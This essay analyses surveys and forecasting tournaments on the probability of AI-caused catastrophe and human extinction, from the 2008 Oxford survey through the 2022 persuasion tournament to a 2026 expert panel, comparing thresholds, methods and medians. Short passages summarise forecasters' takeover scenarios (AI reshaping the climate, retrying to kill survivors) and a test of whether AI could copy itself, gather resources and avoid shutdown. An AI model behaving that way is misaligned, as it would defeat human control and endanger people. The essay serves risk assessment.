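A person whose views stay the same should still give different answers to these questions. For example, someone might think there is a 5% chance that superintelligent AI causes human extinction before 2100, a further 3% chance that it does so later, and a 4% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity without killing everyone. They would answer 5% in the Oxford survey and 12% to the main AI Impacts question. If they also thought that high-level machine intelligence had an 80% chance of ever existing, and that all these disasters required it, they would answer 15% (12 ÷ 0.8) to the question that assumes it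 will exist.

If every group's answers were coherent, the matching medians would suggest that the groups disagreed. The main AI Impacts question covers extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100 along with other outcomes, so coherent respondents would give that extinction a probability no higher than their answer to the whole question. The researchers surveyed in 2023 would therefore have answered the Oxford question with a median of 5% at most, and probably less. On this reading, they were somewhat less worried than the Oxford audience had been.

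That inference is weak, because the answers about losing control of AI show that researchers do not reliably rate a specific outcome as no more likely than a broader one that includes it. Alternatively, respondents may use 5% as a convenient way to say "unlikely, but worth taking seriously", whatever the exact question. It is a round number, and some respondents may have known that earlier surveys had produced it.

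The results from 2022 and 2023 fit that suspicion. The mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%. Because the median can stay the same when opinion shifts that much, matching medians are weak evidence that two groups agree.

The repeated 5% does support the more modest claim that at least half the respondents in several groups put the chance of some AI disaster of the worst kind at 5% or higher. These groups included thousands of researchers with no special interest in the subject.

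### What a single threshold leaves out

A survey with one threshold can record different expectations as the same opinion. For example, three people could all answer 5% to the main AI Impacts question. If AI goes wrong, the first expects it to kill everyone at once, and the second expects machines to take power permanently without killing anybody. The third agrees with the first about extinction but also sees a 40% chance that AI kills a million people in a lesser disaster. On the Oxford questions about a million deaths, a billion deaths and extinction, the first would answer 5% to each and the second 0%. The third would answer at least 40% for a million deaths.

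A 5% chance of extinction from AI implies at least a 5% chance that AI kills a million people. The answer to a question that combines extinction with disempowerment gives no such minimum on its own, because people can lose power and stay alive. The same is true of questions about "existential catastrophe" or a future "drastically less" valuable than it might have been.

Some of the questionnaires included smaller disasters but did not specify a death toll. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a mean probability of 13% to an "on balance bad" outcome, which could mean anything from lasting unemployment to a war that killed a billion people. Müller and Bostrom added this to the 18% for existential catastrophe and reported about a one in three chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad.

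Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. For AI that helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, 73% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the answers whether a respondent chose "extreme" because such an attack seemed likely or because it would be terrible if it happened.

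## The 2022 tournament on the death of a tenth of humanity

Two forecasting projects estimated the probability of AI disasters of different sizes. In the larger one, a tournament held over several months in 2022, participants forecast both the death of a tenth of humanity and extinction. The other, an older series of questions on the public forecasting site Metaculus, used nearly the same lower threshold.

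### The Metaculus questions

A Metaculus user called Tamay started the series in October 2018 and named it after Ragnarök, the destruction of the world in Norse myth. In the series, a catastrophe meant a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. Near extinction meant a catastrophe that reduced the population by at least 95% within 25 years.

*Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, the creator's summary, gives forecasts for 2100 that put more weight on forecasters with good track records. In June 2022, the forecast chance was 3.06% for an AI catastrophe and 1.56% for near extinction by AI. By September 2023, both had roughly doubled, to 6.16% and 3.39%. On both dates, near extinction was a little over half as likely as catastrophe.

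Metaculus also asked directly whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more. Its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) shows a community forecast of 45%, with a range from 13% to 86%, when 241 people had answered. The page for the lead question, Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), shows 22% in about August 2025. A forecast that changes this much is a weak guide, but both figures are far below the 100% implied by the 2008 medians.

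Metaculus rewards accuracy with points, which hardly works for forecasts about 2100. One user joked that the best strategy was to give extinction the lowest possible probability, since nobody would be around to care about the score. Another estimated a chance of around one in 10,000 that a given user would still be alive in 2100, that the site would still exist, and that the user would still care about the points. The points therefore give people almost no reason to lie or to work hard on their forecasts.

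### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other risks. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But she reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the figures of 80 and 89 may be swapped.

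The economist Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the project to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When he looked for earlier estimates, he found a survey from a conference where people had "really quickly written down their forecasts". He didn't name it, but the description fits the Oxford survey. His own team spent about six months writing precise definitions.

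The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their first forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters worked together and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

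The tournament resembled a Delphi study, except that participants argued openly and could win money. They explained their forecasts on an online platform, writing more than five million words, and cash prizes went to those whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each person also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, so the institute could later check some of the forecasts.

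The experts were not a representative sample. According to the full report, about 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the world's most important problems, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The report also found that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger suspected that some of the most worried experts had been too busy to take part, while three superforecasters told him they would not join because they thought the risks were negligible. Selection may therefore have made either group's estimates too high or too low.

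### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

A forecaster can be rewarded for accurately predicting next year's inflation once the figure comes out, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, that feedback on existential risk arrives far too slowly for this. The tournament instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

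In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed splitting forecasters into two independent groups and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. The prize shrinks with the square of the distance, so someone who misses by four percentage points earns a quarter as much as someone who misses by two.

Guessing other people's guesses does not necessarily lead to the truth. In one example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three agree. Any of the three answers is stable once everyone gives it, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the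 serious modelling, and everyone expects such modelling to produce the same answer, only 500 million can win.

The second assumption is doubtful for AI, since the tournament's participants still disagreed after months of work. A person who expects others to be wrong also does better by predicting their error than by stating the truth. Karger and colleagues hoped to prevent this by using forecasters with strong records, whom others would expect to be unbiased.

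Private knowledge poses a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an obscure article has reason to ignore it if the other group has not seen it. Large teams help because if each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But an AI researcher's understanding of the field is harder to come across than an article.

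In a randomised experiment on questions with checkable answers, reciprocal scoring did as well as payment for true accuracy, and both did better than no accuracy incentive. This is good evidence that the method makes people try to be accurate, but it cannot show that their forecasts about 2100 are accurate.

For forecasts beyond 2030, the tournament asked participants for their own probability and for predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would say. It scored participants on their predictions about others.

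### The forecasts for 2100

The tournament's lower AI threshold was the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, which it called a catastrophe. For the upper threshold, extinction, AI had to wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. These were the median forecasts:

| Group | Outcome | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
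| Superforecasters | Extinction | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | Catastrophe | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts | Extinction | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought extinction by 2100 about 18% as likely as catastrophe (0.38 ÷ 2.13), and the AI experts thought it 25% as likely (3 ÷ 12). The same division gives 100% for the 2008 survey. Dividing medians can mislead, as the 2008 figures showed, but the gap is very large. The AI experts gave catastrophe a higher probability than the Oxford respondents had given a billion deaths (12% against 5%), but they gave extinction a lower one (3% against 5%). They evidently expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors.

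The two lower thresholds are similar, since a tenth of humanity was about 800 million people in 2022 and the Oxford question used a billion. Even if AI disasters became rarer with size as quickly as wars do in Hanson's power law, a disaster would be only about 9% less likely to kill a billion people than 800 million. The experts' share would then rise from 25% to roughly 27%.

The five-year limit doesn't explain the difference either. It excludes slower disasters, which the Oxford survey counted, so if anything it makes catastrophes rarer and raises the share that end in extinction. Even a gradual extinction by 2100 would cross the lower threshold, because a population that lost a tenth of its members every five years would still have about a fifth of them left after 78 years.

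The change in wording from "superintelligent AI" to "artificial intelligence" could matter more. A disaster caused by a weaker system would usually leave survivors, so the new wording may explain some of the fall from 100%.

Much of the fall among superforecasters was not specific to AI, though. The same calculation for other dangers gives these shares:

| Cause | Extinction as a share of a billion deaths, 2008 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe, superforecasters, 2022 |
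|---|---|---|
| AI | 100% | 18% |
| Engineered pandemics | 20% | 1.3% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 1.9% |
| Natural pandemics | 1% | 0.2% |

The 2022 pandemic figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because funders worried that a long discussion of engineered diseases might spread dangerous information. The share fell by a similar factor, between five and six, for AI, nuclear war and natural pandemics. Superforecasters apparently thought humanity was harder to wipe out than the Oxford audience had, whatever the cause.

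The estimated risk from AI relative to nuclear war hardly changed between 2008 and 2022. In 2008, the median respondent thought nuclear war was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people (10% against 5%), but AI was five times as likely to cause human extinction (5% against 1%). In 2022, superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity (4% against 2.13%), and AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). A match this close is partly luck, but the 2022 forecasts agreed far more with the Oxford survey's ranking of the two dangers than with its probabilities.

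In the AI forecasts, the share of catastrophe risk that is extinction risk also depends on the date. For 2050, the superforecasters' extinction figure is 4% of their catastrophe figure, compared with 22% for the experts. For the risk added between 2050 and 2100, the shares are almost equal, at 25% for the superforecasters and 27% for the experts. The superforecasters seem to have expected that the AI of the next few decades might do great harm but would very probably be unable to kill everyone. This reading is rough because an extinction after 2050 could complete a catastrophe that began before then.

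The teams' written summaries give several reasons to expect survivors. Millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them. It might also look for resources in space instead of on Earth. Against this, participants argued that an AI could change the environment for its own purposes, for example by cooling the planet, until nobody could live there. AIs might also fight one another for resources and kill humans in the process. And an AI that failed to kill everyone might try again, since it would need to succeed only once.

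Participants who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth on this measure, called reciprocal scoring, the 16 superforecasters had medians of 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the five AI experts had medians of 3% and 0.24%. In both groups, the median for extinction was less than a tenth of the median for catastrophe. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity.

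### Why the two groups stayed apart

The median AI expert's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, and the median superforecaster's fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high, down from twelve. Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris two reasons not to make much of the change. News about AI safety could have caused it, and the test that found it statistically significant treated the forecasts as independent even though participants had been talking to one another.

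Different expectations about AI progress explain only part of the gap. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. For an AI that had written three *New York Times* bestsellers, the dates were 2038 and 2050. The groups disagreed much more about what such systems would do to the world. Experts gave a 25% chance that the global economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 to 3%.

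A survey after the tournament separated the two issues more directly by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

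*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, suggests a psychological explanation for why participants' forecasts did not move closer together. Months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, should have brought them closer if they had weighed all the evidence carefully. Instead, they may have looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, and done so more freely when no result would embarrass them soon. As evidence, the paper reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

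The first finding may have another explanation, since someone who expects the danger to come from AI far beyond human ability has no reason to expect anything strange within two years. Karger compared the problem to telling a flat line from the start of an exponential curve. The second finding is harder to explain away, because participants had an incentive to predict others' views correctly.

Several participants blamed the format. One said that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another had wanted calls to discuss disagreements in depth, and doubted that people could discuss such complex topics well in written comment threads. Karger recalled exchanges in which an expert cited the estimates in Toby Ord's book, a superforecaster answered that these were just one philosopher's opinion, and neither learned much.

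### The follow-up in 2023

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a more intensive discussion would work better. It brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls. The institute called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree.

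The two groups began with median estimates of 25% and 0.10% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and ended at 20% and 0.12%. A large gap was expected because the organisers had chosen people with opposing views. It is more informative that the gap persisted, even though many participants said the arguments had not caused the small changes in the estimates.

Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well, with at least one notable omission. A reader of the report pointed out that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right.

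The participants also searched for "cruxes", events that could be checked by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger, the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The prospects for agreement were poor. A typical pair of opponents differed by 22.7 percentage points, and one of the best questions would narrow that gap by an expected 1.2 points.

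The two sides agreed far more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that the next thousand years would bring one of a wider set of disasters, which included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction.

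The two groups appeared to hold opposite opinions when asked about existential catastrophe by 2100, but similar ones when asked about a broader set of outcomes over a longer period. Because the organisers changed the period and the outcomes together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the change.

The two groups based their forecasts on different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so a forecast of rapid extinction would need very strong evidence. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because history contains no examples. Another thought this was probably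 right, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on those questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual outcomes, as reported in the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

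| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

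The experts did better on all four. Each result alone should lead a reader who had trusted both groups equally on AI progress to favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that figure is too high because the results are not independent. The same rapid improvement in language models lies behind them all.

Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, although AI was an exception. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to trust the tournament's medians more than any one participant's number.

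The surprises about AI progress weaken the case for the superforecasters' 0.38%, because teams that gave low risks had argued that progress might slow down and that new breakthroughs might be necessary. The follow-up survey gives a rough idea of how large the correction should be. Superforecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 put extinction by 2100 at 1%, so faster progress alone would have moved them part of the way towards the experts' 3%. A mathematics competition doesn't settle their remaining doubts, which were about whether advanced AI would want to kill everyone, whether it could, and whether people would let it.

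The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the short-range questions with their estimates of risk by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. Short-range accuracy therefore did not show whose long-run estimates to believe either. One reader of the original announcement had noticed that some forecasters with outstanding recent records, including the group Samotsvety, gave higher AI risks than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and might reflect which forecasters had attracted attention.

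More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, but those about catastrophe will provide very little evidence of which group forecasts better. Superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance that AI would not kill a tenth of humanity by then, and the AI experts gave 99.65%. If no such disaster happens, the result will favour the superforecasters by only about a third of one percent. Questions about AI progress should provide a better comparison. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 survey, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

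## The 2026 expert panel on AI catastrophe and smaller harm events

In spring 2026, more than three years after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger and more varied group about the same outcome, an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. It also asked about a far smaller event that kills 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The experts thought the smaller event was more likely than not by 2050, but that the catastrophe was unlikely even by 2100.

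### Who is on the panel

The institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel roughly once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. To find the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, the organisers listed heavily cited researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers, contributors to leading AI models, prominent economists and staff of policy institutes, and let invitees recommend others.

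About 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the lists (7%) completed a survey. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, while employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. When Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to bring both shares closer to those of the invitees, the results barely changed. However, those first surveys covered AI progress, science and everyday use, and answers about catastrophe might depend more on how many effective altruists respond.

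The superforecasters were recruited through Good Judgment Inc., which keeps a list of them. The public group consisted largely of people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier projects, so its members are more practised at forecasting than the general public. The group was weighted to match the US population.

The ninth survey, Wave 9, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary does not include the number of respondents. According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered that earlier survey. If turnout was similar, Wave 9 had about nine times as many experts as the tournament's question, which 30 AI experts answered.

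Panel members spend much less time on each forecast than the tournament's participants did. In the first three surveys, the median time to complete a whole questionnaire was 44 minutes for experts, 90 for superforecasters and 29 for members of the public. The institute ties rewards to accuracy, though this does little to encourage accuracy in forecasts about 2100.

### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

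For the smaller event, panellists estimated the chance that something driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median estimates of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

The two halves of this threshold are very unequal. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, whereas $100 billion is nearly five times the losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI reported for 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which describes a separate project in which AI models make the forecasts, counts 100,000 deaths the same as $220 billion of damage. At that rate, 50 deaths equal $110 million, about a nine-hundredth of the panel's money threshold. The 62% is therefore mostly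 a forecast about fairly small accidents and attacks, unless forecasters thought AI was much more likely to destroy property than to kill.

Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems that AI runs or assists. They less often expected it to come from transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Several of these causes involve people misusing AI or relying on it too much, which means many forecasters interpreted "AI-driven" broadly.

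The superforecasters' 70% is surprising because superforecasters were the less worried group in the 2022 tournament. They seem to expect AI to kill 50 people but doubt that it will kill hundreds of millions. The public's lower figure is consistent with its lower forecast of AI use. In the panel's first surveys, the median member of the public expected AI to assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while the median expert expected 18%. People who expect AI to be used less have reason to expect fewer accidents with it.

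Experts and superforecasters both estimated that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance of coming by 2035. For an expert who gave the median answers and took the condition to mean an event by 2050, this implies an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. A constant risk of about 4% a year would produce similar figures, so the typical forecaster apparently did not expect the annual risk of a first such event to rise steeply as AI improves.

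### A tenth of humanity

In the panel's questions, a catastrophe is the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period, or more than 800 million people. Panellists forecast the likelihood of such a catastrophe from any cause, and then of one directly caused by AI. They repeated their forecasts under a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

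The experts' medians for an AI catastrophe were:

| Assumption about AI in 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With no assumption about progress, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe from any cause was 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. When rapid progress was assumed, the 2100 median rose to 15%. The institute's summary gives catastrophe medians only for the experts and omits the range of their answers.

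The experts' answers probably ranged widely. On the questions in the first three surveys that let people express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. For example, a quarter of experts expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected them to bring in less than 10%.

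The institute says that risk rises roughly fivefold from the slow-progress scenario to the rapid one. That is correct for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Slow progress until 2030 still leaves seventy years in which AI could become dangerous, which helps explain why the slow scenario's figure for 2100 is 2% and not close to zero.

How likely the rapid scenario is therefore has a large effect on the middle row. In the panel's first survey, the average expert gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario between them. An expert with those views, and with the median answers in the table, would need to put the risk under moderate progress at about 4.4%:

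0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 4.4% + 0.23 × 10% ≈ 5%

The figures are consistent, since 4.4% lies between the slow and rapid answers. If the same expert instead thought rapid progress was 50% likely and slow progress 10% likely, their estimate of the overall risk by 2100 would rise from 5% to about 7%.

There is a good case for moving in that direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress, and that superforecasters and the public had been further off. But this tested only forecasts of speed, so it cannot show whether the experts are right that rapid progress carries a 10% risk. The 23% is also an uncertain starting point, because the question asked what panellists would say about AI progress in 2030, which may differ from what will be true.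 *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the question's wording.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether deaths would ever reach a tenth of humanity. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules first. On a question that did not assume a disaster, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models.

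AI models give higher figures than the experts. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median forecast of four leading models was 6% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, with a range of 1.5% to 7.5%, and 12.3% by 2100. The institute notes that a model had matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark that July. But that benchmark cannot test forecasts about 2050, and the models have probably learned from published estimates of the same risk, so their forecasts are weak as independent evidence.

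### What "directly caused by AI" leaves out

The word "directly" excludes catastrophes in which AI is only a distant cause. Suppose one country attacks another with nuclear weapons because it fears falling behind in AI, and a billion people die from the weapons and the famine that follows. AI helped cause the war, but it caused the deaths only indirectly. The institute's questions for AI models, which it calls similar to the panel's, require AI to be the "proximate cause", meaning the immediate one. On that reading, the war would count only towards the any-cause total.

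An attack with an AI-designed virus is harder to classify, since one forecaster might blame the AI and another might blame the attackers. Unlike the Oxford survey's question, the panel's does not require the AI to be superintelligent, so a catastrophe caused by a fault in a weaker system would count.

The question also excludes some of the AI outcomes that worry people most. It does not cover a takeover that strips humanity of power but kills few people, or a population decline too slow to reach 10% in any five-year period. The institute asks the AI models about human disempowerment separately.

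AI's share of the total risk depends heavily on these distinctions. With no assumption about progress, dividing the experts' median AI risk by their median total risk gives 48% by 2050 (2 ÷ 4.2) and 50% by 2100 (5 ÷ 10). The same calculation for the AI models gives 71% and 65%. For the rapid and slow progress scenarios, the institute instead calculated each expert's own ratio and then took the median, which avoids dividing one median by another. The median share for this century was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

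In their written reasons, experts who gave AI a large share of the risk argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial in their own right. Part of this dispute may be about classification. For example, two people might both see a 3% chance that AI turns on humanity, a 4% chance of a plague that terrorists make with AI's help, and a 3% chance of some unrelated catastrophe, with no overlap between them. If only one of them attributes the plague to AI, that person assigns AI 70% of the risk and the other assigns it 30%, even though their forecasts are the same.

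The experts' medians hint at how they classified wars and plagues made worse by AI. Subtracting the AI figure from the any-cause figure for 2100 leaves about five percentage points both with rapid progress (15 − 10) and with no assumption about progress (10 − 5). In the slow scenario, a 2% AI risk that makes up 30% of the total implies a total of about 6.7%, which again leaves nearly five points. If experts had attributed these wars and plagues to other causes, and had expected rapid progress to make them more common, the remainder should have grown. Perhaps they mostly attributed those deaths to AI, or expected AI to prevent about as many such disasters as it caused. Subtracting medians is too crude to show which.

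### Whether experts have changed their minds since 2022

The 2022 tournament used the same threshold, five-year window and dates. Its AI experts gave medians of 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, compared with the 2026 panel's 0.3%, 2% and 5%. The panel's forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are less than half the tournament's. Its 2030 forecast is only slightly lower, but it covers about four and a half years instead of more than eight, so the implied risk per year is about 50% higher.

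Most of the difference may come from who answered. Many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism, whereas the panel's lists favoured prominent computer scientists, economists and company staff. The two sets of medians do not show that any individual became less worried.

The panel does provide evidence about the same people over time, though on a different subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panellists repeated a forecast from nine months earlier about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. They used a ten-level scale on which credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups came to expect a larger effect from AI,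 whether good or bad. The panel's experts also link faster progress to greater danger, so their fear of catastrophe probably did not fall over the same months.

### Between 50 deaths and 800 million

An AI disaster that killed a million people would be 20,000 times as deadly as the lower of the panel's two AI thresholds requires, but would fall far short of the upper one. Treated as a single forecast, the experts' medians imply a 2% to 62% chance of such a disaster by 2050.

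Hanson's power law can help narrow this down. If disasters occur independently, 62% and 2% correspond to averages of about 0.97 and 0.02 events by 2050. The average falls about 48-fold while the death toll rises 16-million-fold, which gives an exponent α of about 0.23. On that curve, the chance of an AI disaster with at least a million deaths by 2050 is about 9%. The exponent lies between the 0.1 implied by the Oxford survey's answers about AI and the 0.41 that Hanson cites for wars.

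The 9% is only an interpolation. The 62% includes some events that would cause $100 billion of damage but kill nobody, so the curve starts too high. The probability also may not fall smoothly as the death toll rises. Someone who expects AI to cause industrial accidents, and separately fears that it will one day attack all of humanity, could give the median answer to both questions and still think a disaster with a million deaths is hardly more likely than one with 800 million.

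## Recent estimates at the threshold of a million deaths

The 2026 panel's questions jump from 50 deaths to 800 million, but two other groups have recently made estimates at the Oxford survey's lowest threshold, a million deaths. A small team of forecasters put the chance of an AI disaster on that scale at about 10% within ten years. In a much larger study, experts put the chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years as high as 21.5% for a single type of AI risk, although their definition also covered large financial losses. Both figures are high for such short periods, given that the Oxford respondents put the chance at 10% for the whole period to 2100, but the questions differ too much for the gap to show that opinion has changed.

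### Seven forecasters on the next ten years

On 22 October 2024, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) published seven members' estimates of how likely various disasters were to cause more than a million direct deaths in any single year of the next ten. The members made these estimates partly to guide Sentinel, an organisation that watches for early signs of catastrophe, such as the spread of mpox to new countries.

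They put war at 23%, natural pandemics at 22%, and causes missing from their list at 21%. They put a third world war at 12%, AI at 10%, and no other cause above 2.5%.

Six of the seven gave a figure for AI, and their answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety combined them with the geometric mean of the odds. This method turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the six odds together, takes the sixth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

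(0.0101 × 0.0204 × 0.111 × 0.190 × 0.538 × 0.667)^(1/6) ≈ 0.108

0.108 / 1.108 ≈ 9.7%

The median of the six answers, the statistic that Sandberg and Bostrom used, is 13%. The mean is higher, at 17.3%, because of the two highest answers.

The forecasters could draw on history for war and pandemics. They counted four pandemics in the past century that passed the threshold, including COVID-19 and HIV/AIDS, which implies a 34% chance per decade. Most of them gave lower estimates, citing reasons such as better treatments and the lessons of COVID-19. For war, one forecaster used death rates from 1400 to 2000 to estimate a 21.5% chance.

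AI has no such record. One forecaster admitted to wavering between 0.2% and 20%, and joked about taking the geometric mean of these moods, which would be about 2%. Another broke the problem into steps, with a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance that AI kills a million people if it arrives, and a 20% chance if it does not:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

This matches the highest of the six answers. It also includes an estimate of how likely superintelligence is to arrive, which the Oxford survey lacked, so anyone who disagrees about timing can adjust the result. If the chance of superintelligence were 10% instead of 40%, the same reasoning would give 25%.

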